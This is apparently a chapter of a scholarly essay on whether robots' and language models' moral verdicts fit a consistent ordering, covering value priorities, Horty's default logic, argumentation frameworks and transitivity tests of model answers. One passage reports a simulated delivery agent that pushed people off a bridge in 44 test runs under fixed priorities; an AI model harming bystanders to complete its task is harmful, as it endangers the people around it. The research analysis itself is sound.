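*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes choose a response without having any underlying preference, so developers should ask what an answer measures before deciding how to pool it. A cycle in pooled data could therefore come from guessing, from people who are each consistent but disagree with one another, or from individuals who judge different pairs by different features, as *REBEL* (2024) suggests, citing May. Even answers from a single language model can form a cycle when pooled, because they can reflect several consistent orderings, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict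 language model preferences* (2026).

To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to have the same annotators judge all three pairs more than once. If annotators were guessing, their answers would change between rounds. If each annotator's answers were stable and fitted an ordering, the cycle would come from disagreement between annotators, and asking them to be more careful would not remove it.

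## When the same two values are ranked differently in different situations

Designers' verdicts can also seem to conflict because two values rank differently in different situations. Suppose the woman swallows a week's supply of heart tablets at once and asks the robot to tell nobody. The robot should get help, because her safety matters more than her privacy. If she skips a vitamin pill and asks for the same secrecy, the robot should keep quiet, because privacy now matters more. A strict priority between the two values can't give both verdicts unless the designers treat the risk from a missed vitamin as zero.

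### Three explanations for a reversal

The simplest explanation is that the amounts differ. Suppose telling the daughter cuts the risk of serious harm by 30 percentage points after the overdose and by 0.001 points after the missed vitamin. If the loss of privacy from telling one person is as bad as one point of risk, telling is better by 29 points in the first case and worse by 0.999 points in the second. Privacy and preventing harm have the same weights on both evenings.

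A third value, autonomy, may also be involved. If the daughter hears about the vitamin, she will stand over her mother until she swallows it, overriding a decision her mother made with a clear head. After an overdose, the mother may be too confused to decide anything about her treatment. Autonomy then counts against telling the daughter about the vitamin, but not about the overdose.

The remaining possibility is that the importance of privacy itself changes. To find such a case, designers have to hold everything else fixed. Suppose that on each of two evenings, telling the daughter would cut the risk by two points and reveal one secret to one person. On the first evening, the woman wants to hide that she has refused her tablet. On the second, a visiting nephew wants to hide that he has stolen her tablets. Many people would have the robot tell the daughter about the theft but keep the woman's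 secret.

The risk and the number of people told are the same on both evenings, so no weights on these two numbers can give both answers. GenEth, the program that learned rules from ethicists' cases, would need another duty or finer degrees to tell the evenings apart. The designers could, for example, count only the people who learn an *innocent* secret. The nephew's case would then differ from the woman's in amount, and privacy would have the same importance in both. So whether a value has changed in importance depends partly on how the designers measure it.

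### Ross, Kagan and Dancy

Ross thought that duties such as keeping promises and preventing harm have no fixed rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as a generalist about prima facie duties and a particularist about overall duty. On his view, having promised to do something is always a reason to do it, but no exceptionless principle determines when that reason outweighs others. This view is compatible with all three explanations.

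Shelly Kagan's argument bears more directly on whether importance can change. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan called these "contrast" arguments, according to *The Significance of Value Additivity*. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected to drawing a general conclusion from one such pair, because a factor that makes a difference in one pair may make a smaller difference, or none, in another. The general conclusion follows only if each factor adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever else is true of the case. Self-defence is a counterexample to that assumption. Killing usually seems worse than letting someone die, but pushing a murderous attacker into a pit seems no worse than leaving him in a pit he fell into.

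Factors may multiply instead of adding. Let the cost of telling be

P × people told × c

where c is 1 for an innocent secret and 0 for a secret that conceals a wrong. Suppose P is worth three points of risk. Telling the daughter cuts the risk by two points, which isn't enough to justify revealing the woman's refusal, but it is enough to justify revealing the nephew's theft, because c is 0. The formula is the same on both evenings and gives every option a number, so the options still have an ordering each evening.

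Addition has advantages too. According to *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, it helps explain why competing considerations seem to pull us in different directions, and it supports the use of contrast cases. It is also convenient for designers, who could measure once how bad it is to tell someone and use that figure everywhere, but this convenience is not evidence that values add up. *The Significance of Value Additivity* points out that tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish, which designers would not discover by tasting each ingredient separately.

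Jonathan Dancy went further than Ross. According to PhilPapers' summary in *Moral particularism*, his holism about reasons is the view that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason against it. The pleasure an action brings is often a reason to do it, but Dancy thinks that when a boy squashes worms for fun, the boy's pleasure counts against the act. The nephew's request may be similar, since a request for secrecy is normally a reason to keep quiet but could be a reason to tell when it comes from a thief.

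Generalists reply that a fuller principle covers each case, much like Donagan's rules with built-in conditions. For example, a request for secrecy might count unless it conceals a wrong done to someone else. The same principle then applies on both evenings, which differ only in whether its exception applies. Critics of Dancy add that his examples concern reasons that depend on deeper ones, and that some deeper reasons, such as an animal's suffering, seem to always count the same way.

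A particularist can answer that the exception needs exceptions of its own. If the nephew's only offence was eating the woman's chocolates, perhaps the robot should keep his secret. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) describes particularists as denying that anyone can state in finite terms when a fact gives us a reason. A robot can't fully conform to this view because its program is a finite rule that produces all its verdicts, even if that rule consists of billions of learned numbers that nobody can read. In practice, designers need to know whether a list of conditions short enough for people to check would cover the situations their robot will face.

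Predictability is one reason to want such a list. A *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Dancy's 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* compares two imaginary agents. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, and Patty is predictable because she reliably assesses the relevant reasons. This seems right about people, but to predict Patty, we have to assess reasons much as she does. A family has less basis for assuming that a robot assesses reasons much as they do.

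### Rules about which rule wins

The philosopher John Horty developed a logic in which priorities can change with the situation. It uses default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. In a standard example, Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If the rule about Quakers has priority, it follows that he was a pacifist (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Horty's 2012 book, *Reasons as Defaults*). Horty's 2007 paper of the same name also allows default rules to set the priorities. A fact can then be both a reason to act and a reason to give one reason priority over another.

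Suppose the care robot has these five rules:

| Name | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | she asked for secrecy | keep quiet |
| Warning | she may come to harm | tell the family |
| Everyday priority | she asked for secrecy | Secrecy outranks Warning |
| Emergency priority | her life is in danger | Warning outranks Secrecy |
| Emergencies first | none | Emergency priority outranks Everyday priority |

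A rule is triggered when its condition holds. A triggered rule defeats another if it has higher priority and their conclusions conflict. The robot looks for what Horty calls a proper scenario, a set containing exactly those triggered rules that no rule defeats and that don't conflict with the conclusions of the set. After the overdose, it can reason as follows:

1. The conditions of all five rules hold.
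2. Nothing conflicts with Emergencies first, so the robot accepts it.
3. Emergency priority therefore outranks Everyday priority. Their conclusions conflict, because Secrecy and Warning can't each outrank the other. Emergency priority defeats Everyday priority.
4. Warning therefore outranks Secrecy. The robot can't both tell the family and keep quiet, so Warning defeats Secrecy.
5. The robot tells the family.

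Of the five rules, Emergencies first, Emergency priority and Warning are accepted, and they form the only proper scenario. When she misses a vitamin, her life isn't in danger, so Emergency priority is not triggered. Everyday priority then applies, so Secrecy defeats Warning and the robot keeps quiet.

Without Emergencies first, the overdose case would have two proper scenarios. In one, the robot accepts Emergency priority and tells the family. In the other, it accepts Everyday priority and keeps quiet. Designers who write rules about priorities therefore have to decide which of those rules take precedence when they conflict.

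### Learning priorities from a moral judge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed combining a simpler version of Horty's logic, in which the priorities are fixed, with learning by trial and error. Lisa Dargasz built such an agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. It starts with no moral rules and learns them from a "moral judge":

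1. The agent receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is in the water.
2. It finds the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random.
3. If the chosen rules require a task such as a rescue, a network trained for that task takes over. If they only forbid something, the agent continues its ordinary work while a filter blocks forbidden actions.
4. If the judge objects, it names the duty the agent failed to fulfil and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent adds this as a rule, if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it has just followed.

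Dargasz tested the agent in a simulated grid world, where it had to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fell into the water, and the agent could push someone in by colliding with them on the bridge. A program served as the judge and taught the agent to rank rescuing people above not pushing them. In 1,000 test runs after training, the agent always delivered the package. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the agent carried out a rescue every time. The two duties conflicted in 44 runs, and in those the agent pushed someone off the bridge.

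For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, which adds an ethical weight to the reward. This agent waited for the bridge to clear and saved everyone without pushing anybody. Dargasz argues that it had overfitted to the simulation, because it relied on having learned how long people there take to drown, which may differ elsewhere. This is a reasonable objection to trusting the weighted agent in a real river. But the comparison also shows a drawback of the fixed priority, since the 44 collisions happened even though there was time to wait.

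Dargasz suggests using Horty's variable priorities to deal with this, but has not yet built the design. One rule would rank not pushing above rescue if some safe action still left a good enough prospect of rescue, and another would rank rescue first if not. The threshold for "good enough" is a moral choice, and Dargasz thinks the judge should help set it, so that programmers don't decide alone. One advantage is that people can inspect the threshold, because it is part of a rule.

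Until then, a judge whose priorities vary could leave a robot unable to act on either value. Suppose the care robot learns in the same way, and its list of facts records only that the woman "may come to harm" and "asked for secrecy". After the overdose, the judge teaches it to rank Warning above Secrecy. After the missed vitamin, the judge teaches it the reverse. Under the published update rule, the robot keeps both rankings, so each rule defeats the other. Whenever the two conflict, the robot acts on neither duty and returns to its ordinary work. Further objections from the judge don't help, because the update ranks the corrected rule above the one the robot followed, and the robot followed neither.

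More specific facts would solve the problem. If the list distinguished an overdose from a missed vitamin, the robot could learn a separate rule for each and rank the overdose rule above Secrecy and the vitamin rule below it. A fixed ordering of reasons can therefore put safety ahead of privacy on one evening and behind it on the other, which a fixed ordering of values can't do.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to fixed orderings of values. They discuss later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks an agent's values in strict priority, which makes the relative importance of any two values the same in every situation. Someone who can either save a drowning child or keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner should save the child. But most philosophers think a promise can matter more than someone's welfare in other situations.

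The objection is strong against strict priority, and Ross's example of an important promise and a mild harm shows that it applies even when the importance of each value stays the same. It is weaker against weights, which can account for how much of each value is at stake, although weights chosen to imitate a strict priority have the same problem. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues count the agent's own task as one of its ethical values and let it outrank some of the others. This is a separate objection, because an agent with flexible priorities could still put its delivery before a rescue.

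Designers can fix some priorities and let others depend on the situation. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a proposal by Slavkovik and others for cars in which safety might always come before comfort. Punctuality could come before saving energy when the passenger is going to an important meeting, but after it on a leisure trip. In some contexts neither would have priority, and the car could ask the passenger or a fleet management system to decide.

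### Arguments before different audiences

In value-based argumentation, which the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2003, each argument promotes a value, and an audience is defined by how it ranks the values. When one argument attacks another, the attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The audience then accepts the arguments that can be defended against the successful attacks.

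After the overdose, the argument for telling the family is that the tablets may kill the woman, and this argument promotes safety. The argument for keeping quiet is that she asked for secrecy, and it promotes privacy. The two arguments attack each other. If the daughter ranks safety first, only the attack on keeping quiet succeeds, so she accepts telling the family. The woman's lawyer accepts keeping quiet if he ranks privacy first, because then only the attack on telling succeeds.

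The missed vitamin case has a third argument, that skipping one pill does no harm. This is a factual claim, and in Bench-Capon's system facts can outrank every value. It defeats the argument for telling the family, and no other argument attacks it. The daughter and the lawyer therefore both accept keeping quiet. The daughter's verdict differs from the one she reached in the overdose case, even though her ordering of values is the same, because the argument for telling the family relies on a danger that a missed vitamin doesn't pose.

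This helps designers separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, because a verdict that every audience accepts doesn't depend on how anyone ranks the values. But after the overdose, someone still has to choose the robot's audience. If the designers choose a new one every evening, they can get either argument accepted whenever the two simply attack each other.

### When consistency tests nothing

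Every method of this kind has the same difficulty. If enough features of a situation can change the priorities, designers can make any list of verdicts consistent. The verdicts from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday formed a cycle that no ranking of values could reproduce. With changing priorities, three rules are enough:

- If the television is broken, safety outranks privacy.
- If the telephone is down, autonomy outranks safety.
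- If the care service requires action, privacy outranks autonomy.

Only one rule applies each evening, so the rules never conflict. But the rules only repeat what the designers said. On Thursday, when everything works and the care service requires nothing, no rule applies, and the robot has no more guidance than before.

A few features can be enough to cause this problem. Five yes-or-no features distinguish 32 kinds of situation. If the designers allow a separate ranking for each kind, 60 verdicts amount to fewer than two per kind on average. A cycle among three options requires at least three verdicts about the same kind of situation, so most kinds would have too few to reveal one. Adding features has the same effect as adding values in Cover's theorem, where weights can fit even random verdicts if there are enough values.

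Particularists face a related objection. If anything can be a reason in a suitable context, the colour of the woman's curtains seems to have the same moral standing as her pain. Some particularists reply that pain is a reason by default, while the colour of curtains is a reason only in special circumstances. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that no plausible way of drawing this distinction does enough to prevent such "flattening" of the moral landscape, and that it is better to reject the idea that anything can be a reason.

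In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. This is the limit applied earlier to the example of home, Rome and the mountains. He concluded that transitivity rules nothing out unless some preferences are unreasonable.

Some distinctions clearly fail his test. Nobody has a reason to prefer telling the daughter while the television is broken to telling her while it works. The order in which options appear on a screen also gives nobody a reason to prefer one of them, though it can change a language model's answer.

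Keeping quiet is a harder case. On Monday the robot could have telephoned the family, so its silence would have been a failure to warn them. On Tuesday the telephone was down, and silence was no such failure. If this justifies preferring Tuesday's silence to Monday's, they are two different options and the cycle disappears. The three verdicts then fit this ordering, from best to worst:

1. keep quiet when the robot can't call
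2. press her
3. tell the family
4. keep quiet when the robot could have called

On Thursday the telephone works, so the first option isn't available. The new distinction then implies that the robot should switch off the television until the woman takes her tablet. Designers who find this unacceptable have to withdraw one of their verdicts or find another distinction that passes the test.

Designers can't settle such cases by applying Broome's test mechanically, because they need moral judgement to decide which differences justify a preference. They may also be tempted to approve whichever distinction makes their verdicts consistent. One safeguard is to ask about the distinction separately, ideally with people who haven't seen the cycle. Another is to fix the list of relevant features before judging new cases. If the designers have already said that only danger to life puts safety above privacy,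 a single verdict that favours safety to prevent a broken wrist could prove them wrong.

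## Whether people's and machines' moral verdicts fit an ordering

People and language models often answer the same moral question differently when asked again, so one round of verdicts can contain a cycle by chance. To find out whether the verdicts fit an ordering, researchers need to know how often each answer occurs, and they need a rule for how much variation an ordering allows.

### Three tests for answers that vary

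Suppose a designer compares three options for the care robot, X, Y and Z, two at a time and many times over. Researchers can apply three tests to the percentages:

1. The half test: some ordering agrees with at least half of the answers on every pair. The designer may then have one ordering and make mistakes in applying it.
2. The 90% test: some ordering agrees with at least 90% of the answers on every pair.
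3. The mixture test: the answers could come from several orderings, with the designer free to use a different one for each answer.

Write P(XY) for the share of answers that put X above Y. Any mixture of orderings satisfies this inequality for every three options:

P(XY) + P(YZ) − P(XZ) ≤ 1

The proof starts with a single ordering, for which each P is 1 if the ordering contains that comparison and 0 if it doesn't. If the ordering puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z, so the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise, at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the left side is at most 1. A mixture of orderings averages these values, so its left side is also at most 1.

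The tests can disagree about the same answers:

| X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Half test | 90% test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ | fail | fail | pass |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | pass | fail | pass |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | pass | fail | fail |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | pass | pass | fail |

The answers in the first row would arise if the designer picked safety, autonomy or privacy at random before each answer and followed that value's ranking. In the earlier vote among values, those rankings were X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Each answer comes from a consistent ordering, but most put X above Y, most put Y above Z, and most put Z above X. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, use three rankings of this kind to argue that researchers should stop using the half test to judge whether a person's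 preferences are transitive. They also object that it treats 51% and 99% alike. Both objections seem right, but the half test is still useful to designers who want their robot to have a single ordering.

In the last two rows, every answer puts X above Y and Y above Z. Every ordering in the mixture would therefore have to put X above Z, but some answers don't. The mixture test doesn't allow for occasional mistakes, so even answers that follow one ordering very closely can fail it.

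The first row also suggests another reading of May's experiment with the 62 students and the marriage partners. If each student had picked a criterion at random for every question, the choices of about 18 would have formed a cycle in the direction that majority rule predicts, and those of about two would have formed one in the other direction. May found 17 cycles in the predicted direction and none in the other. His students may have had only consistent orderings and switched between them from question to question.

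With up to five options, researchers can settle the mixture test by applying the inequality to every set of three options, in every order. With seven options, the complete list contains 87,472 inequalities, according to Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, so it is easier to use linear programming to check whether some weighted average of the 5,040 possible orderings reproduces the percentages.

### People's verdicts

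*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) applied tests like these to 28 people. All 28 people's answers were consistent both with a single ordering plus errors and with a mixture of orderings. A stricter version of the single-ordering explanation, which allowed few errors, did poorly, so people did not follow one ordering firmly. A statistical comparison of the explanations favoured the mixture.

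This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the test is lenient. Researchers estimate a person's percentages from a limited number of answers, so a person fails only if the violation is too large to be due to chance.

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested 1,745 people on choices that allow compromise. The participants read about a war that country A is certain to win. If A bombs civilians, the enemy surrenders sooner and fewer soldiers die. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers die if A bombs nobody, none die if it kills 4 million civilians, and three other options lie in between. Each participant chose what felt morally right in 21 such scenarios, for two versions of the war. In one version, neither the civilians nor the soldiers were willingly involved in the war. In the other, either the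 civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

In at least one version, 71% of participants made compromises. Participants who gave one group strict priority would always have spared all the civilians or saved all the soldiers. Fixed weights can't explain the compromises either, because the options in each scenario lie roughly on a straight line, so a weighted sum of lives is highest at one end. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answers in which each additional life in a group counts slightly less as more of that group survive. This function puts compromises near the top of the ordering, which designers could not reproduce by multiplying lives by fixed weights.

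The compromises are also evidence against a theory, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, that the emotional prohibition against harming bystanders is not negotiable. If the theory were true, people would choose only the extremes, apart from occasional mistakes.

To look for contradictions, Guzmán and colleagues assumed that saving more people from either group is better. Take two of their scenarios, with all numbers in millions:

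| | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|
| First scenario, option A | 2 | 0 |
| First scenario, option B | 0 | 7 |
| Second scenario, option C | 2 | 2 |
| Second scenario, option D | 0 | 6 |

Suppose B is better than D, and C is better than A. Someone who chooses A over B, and later D over C, has made choices that form a cycle, because A ranks at least as high as B, B ranks above D, D ranks at least as high as C, and C ranks above A.

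Between 71% and 78% of participants, depending on the version, never contradicted themselves in this way across the 21 scenarios. Random choices produce a median of 61 contradictions. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated participants who responded to the numbers of lives as real people did on average but otherwise chose at random. These simulated participants produced a median of 45 contradictions.

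Some of this consistency requires no weighing. In the version where neither group was willing, 31% of participants gave the same extreme answer all 21 times, which can't produce a contradiction. Of the remaining participants, about 58% had no contradictions, compared with 1% of random choosers. But the scenarios involve only two groups of lives, so they provide little evidence of whether people could be equally consistent about seven different values.

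The participants' rankings also changed sensibly with the situation. On a scale where the weights of civilians and soldiers add up to 1, civilians had a weight of 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Most people were still consistent within each version.

### Five language models and seven moral principles

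Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, adapted the experiment of Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues for five language models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They used seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity) from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory of universal moral concerns.

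Each situation describes in one sentence someone violating one principle. In one group of seven, for example, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel (physical care), someone cheats strangers at cards (fairness), and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (loyalty). The seven situations in a group make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used six groups, ranging from the most severe violations to the mildest, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model, or 60 sets in all.

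The models had to answer "1" or "2" to say which situation was morally worse. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and it computes a probability for each possible next token before picking one. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so they didn't have to repeat the questions. The table gives the number of sets, out of 12, that passed each test:

| Model | Half test | 90% test | Mixture test |
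|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Thirty-six sets fit one ordering, far more than guessing would produce, since random verdicts on seven items fit an ordering only 0.24% of the time. But most of these orderings were weak. DeepSeek, for example, passed the half test nine times but never the 90% test, so in each of those sets it was well short of certain, and perhaps close to undecided, on at least one pair.

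The count of 13 sets that fit a mixture may understate how closely the models' answers fit one, because the models' probabilities are exact and even a tiny violation counts. Wasson and colleagues don't state how much rounding error their test tolerates. One of Llama 4's sets passed the 90% test but failed the mixture test, as do the answers in the last row of the earlier example.

### Swapping the two situations

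It makes no moral difference which of two situations a question lists first. Yet when Wasson and colleagues swapped the two situations, the ranking or the list of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. In eight cases, the swap changed whether the verdicts fit a single ordering.

The figure of 26 includes both small and large changes. In the group with the most severe violations, GPT-5.2 swapped only sanctity and authority, which were next to each other in its ranking. Grok moved physical care from first place to sixth in the fourth group. Llama 4's two rankings of the fifth group are exact opposites except for one pair of neighbours, so it reversed 20 of its 21 verdicts. This would happen if Llama 4 had given the same digit in nearly every comparison, whichever situation the digit stood for.

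Always choosing the same answer position can even create an ordering. Suppose a questionnaire lists the seven situations in the same sequence in every pair, so that fairness comes before loyalty, loyalty before authority, and so on. A model that always answers "1" would then pass all three tests with a perfect ranking, although its answers don't depend on the content of the questions. Swapping the order within each pair would reveal this, because the ranking would reverse. Wasson and colleagues accept that fitting an ordering is necessary for weighing moral considerations but doesn't prove that a model has weighed them.

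It is also unclear whether the rankings order moral values or only the particular acts used to represent them. Human raters had judged the physical-care violation more serious than the loyalty violation in all six groups, so a model that puts physical care first may be responding to how bad the acts are, for example running over a squirrel compared with sponsoring a bake sale. This doesn't affect the three tests, which check only whether the seven situations have an ordering.

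Wasson and colleagues needed token probabilities, which also limits their results. They left out Anthropic's Claude models because Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities. They also switched off reasoning, the text that many models generate before they answer, because they couldn't extract the probabilities after it.

### What pooling hides

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before they look for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues tested the effect of this by averaging the 12 probabilities for each pair of principles. Four of the five models then passed both the half test and the mixture test, and Llama 4 failed both. The four rankings were almost identical, with violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. Gemini's average passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 separate sets did.

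A small example shows how this can happen:

| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 100% | 100% | 60% | fail |
| Reversed order | 0% | 0% | 40% | fail |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | pass |

The model gives firm but opposite verdicts in the two conditions, so their average looks like indifference. Pooling can only help a model pass the mixture test, because averaging sets of verdicts that each fit a mixture produces another mixture.

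Pooling can change the result of the half test in either direction. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the first set has 90%, 60% and 90% for the same three comparisons and fits the ordering X, Y, Z. The second has 20%, 90% and 0% and fits the ordering Y, Z, X. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a cycle. Averaging can thus make two consistent sets look inconsistent, much as majority voting among consistent voters can produce a cycle.

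Wasson and colleagues call the pooled rankings an artefact and say that for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matches none of the model's individual rankings. Their detailed results contradict this for GPT-5.2, which gave the pooled ranking in the fourth group, in both presentation orders. The claim holds for DeepSeek and Grok, and also for Gemini.

Whether pooling is a mistake depends on what researchers pool. Averaging over the two presentation orders is defensible because it cancels the effect of order, which nobody thinks should matter, but a good ranking might depend on severity, so averaging over mild and severe violations is harder to defend. Wasson and colleagues pooled both at once, so their result doesn't show which kind of averaging created the agreement between models.

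The same caution applies to the human experiment, which Wasson and colleagues cite as an example of research that pools answers. All 28 people passed, but that result is better compared with the four of five language models that passed when their answers were pooled than with the 13 of 60 unpooled sets that passed. The gap between people and models is then much smaller.

### Several orderings in one model

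Chawla, Thompson and Young argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model's verdicts might form a cycle because the model has several consistent orderings. They had seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, compare every pair of items in lists of 50. One task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The others were to pick the funnier joke, the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life.

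The first test was whether each item could have one fixed score, with independent noise in every comparison. If so, whenever X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, X must beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. This is stricter than requiring only that X beat Z at least half the time. For example, if X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time and X beats Z 55% of the time, the results meet the weaker requirement but not the stricter one.

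In nearly all cases, the models' choices broke the rule by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such results are a problem for research that gives each outcome a single score, as Mazeika and colleagues did in 2025, because this method produces a ranking even when the answers contain cycles. The Bradley–Terry model did the same for the household robot scenes.

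Chawla and colleagues then allowed each model up to five sets of scores. In each comparison, the model draws one set at random and chooses according to its scores, with some noise. They counted the sets using an effective number, which gives less weight to sets the model rarely uses. For the Moral Machine, this number was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.57 for people's answers. The most common human ordering accounted for 59% of comparisons and tended to protect vulnerable people, such as children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26% and protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

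Several orderings usually predicted held-out answers at least as well as one ordering did. The improvement was largest for the Moral Machine and the half-lives.

The half-life results are a reason to doubt Chawla and colleagues' view that multiple orderings on moral questions come from competing values, because competing values can't explain multiple orderings of isotopes. The city task raises the same doubt. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 put it third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but confusion could explain the moral answers too. They acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the orderings they inferred exist in the models.

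Gemma 4 31B is harder to account for with their explanation. Its Moral Machine answers broke the rule for a single score, but multiple orderings can't be the reason, because the fitted model needed only one ordering for those answers. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is doubtful because it is close to the maximum of five, and in simulations the method recovered known orderings less accurately when there were five.

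### Why the findings on mixtures seem to disagree

Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of orderings rarely fits, while Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture often predicts better than one ordering. The same model answering the same questions could have produced both results, because a mixture can predict better than one ordering and still not fit. The papers also share no language model, and their tasks differ greatly.

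The most important difference is probably that Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and both presentation orders, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested one presentation order at a time. Chawla and colleagues repeated only the single-score test within fixed conditions. A model that has one ordering for one wording and a different ordering for another would therefore appear to have a mixture. Pooling can make a mixture fit even when it fits none of the separate sets, as happened with Gemini's answers.

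The papers also set different standards. Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities, while Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture makes smaller prediction errors than a single ordering, which it can do and still be wrong.

Researchers use the term "random utility model" in two ways, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober pointed out in 2010. Chawla and colleagues, who reject such models, mean fixed scores plus independent noise. Wasson and colleagues use nearly the same name for any mixture of orderings. The answers that Chawla and colleagues present as evidence against random utility could therefore pass what Wasson and colleagues call a random utility test.

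The kind of data Chawla and colleagues already have could settle the disagreement. If their fitted mixtures were exactly right, the percentages would pass the mixture test, because each noisy set of scores is equivalent to a mixture of orderings. Applying the test to one wording and one presentation order at a time would show whether the multiple orderings still appear when the data are not pooled.

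### Rankings that shift as a dilemma gets worse

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 3,302 dilemmas that escalate over five steps. They illustrate this with someone who finds a wallet while desperate for money. A stranger then claims it but seems unfamiliar with it, and finally threatens the finder with a knife. At each step, the model chose between two actions and could see the earlier steps and its own earlier choices. Three language models, two of them among the nine tested, labelled each action with the value it served.

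Some rankings reversed between the first step and the last. Llama 3 70B favoured authority over liberty in 62% of their conflicts at the first step and in 33% at the fifth. Its preference for loyalty over sanctity rose from 22% to 59%. These shifts need not be inconsistent, since a model with fixed weights could give the same answers if a later step puts different amounts of each value at stake.

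Wu and colleagues also report that several models have non-transitive preferences. Their example from DeepSeek-V3 doesn't support this:

| Comparison | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Care over sanctity | 59% |
| Sanctity over fairness | 57% |
| Care over fairness | 52% |

These percentages fit the ordering care, sanctity, fairness, so they pass the half test. They also pass the mixture test, since 0.59 + 0.57 − 0.52 is well below 1. They fail the 90% test because the preferences are weak. They also fail the rule for a single score, which would require care to beat fairness at least 59% of the time. Neither failure indicates a cycle. The percentages are averages over many different dilemmas, so even if they had formed a cycle, pooling could have caused it.

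The paper also shows how the way results are summarized can change a ranking. By overall share of wins, fairness ranked above sanctity for most of the nine models, but in direct conflicts between the two, sanctity won 57% of the time on average. Both results can be correct because a value's overall share of wins depends on which other values it conflicts with.

### Reasoning models and robots

Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning before an answer makes verdicts more consistent. Chawla and colleagues included some reasoning models and recorded the answers they gave after reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons first, is usefully compared with Qwen 2.5 14B, which answers directly, because DeepSeek-R1 14B builds on a Qwen model of the same size. When wording and presentation order were held fixed, DeepSeek-R1's violations of the single-score rule were between 37% and 61% smaller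 than Qwen's for jokes, cities and half-lives, but about twice as large for the Moral Machine.

This comparison covers only one pair of small models, which differ in more than whether they reason. Still, it is evidence against assuming that reasoning will make a robot's moral verdicts more consistent because it helps with factual ones. One possible explanation is that a model can reach a different consideration each time it reasons about a moral question, whereas a question about a city's population has a single correct answer.

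These experiments on language models all used written questions, and none involved a robot that carried out its choice. A robot can also be inconsistent in the middle of an action, as Winfield's rescue robot was when it switched between two stand-ins for humans. A questionnaire that records one answer per dilemma would miss this.

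## What a robot can do when its verdicts do not fit together

Designers who find a cycle in their robot's verdicts have to remove it or let the robot act despite it. Suppose they compare three values in pairs and say how confident they are in each verdict:

| Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|
| safety over autonomy | 90% |
| autonomy over privacy | 80% |
| privacy over safety | 60% |

There are several remedies. They preserve different parts of these verdicts and make different people answerable for the result.

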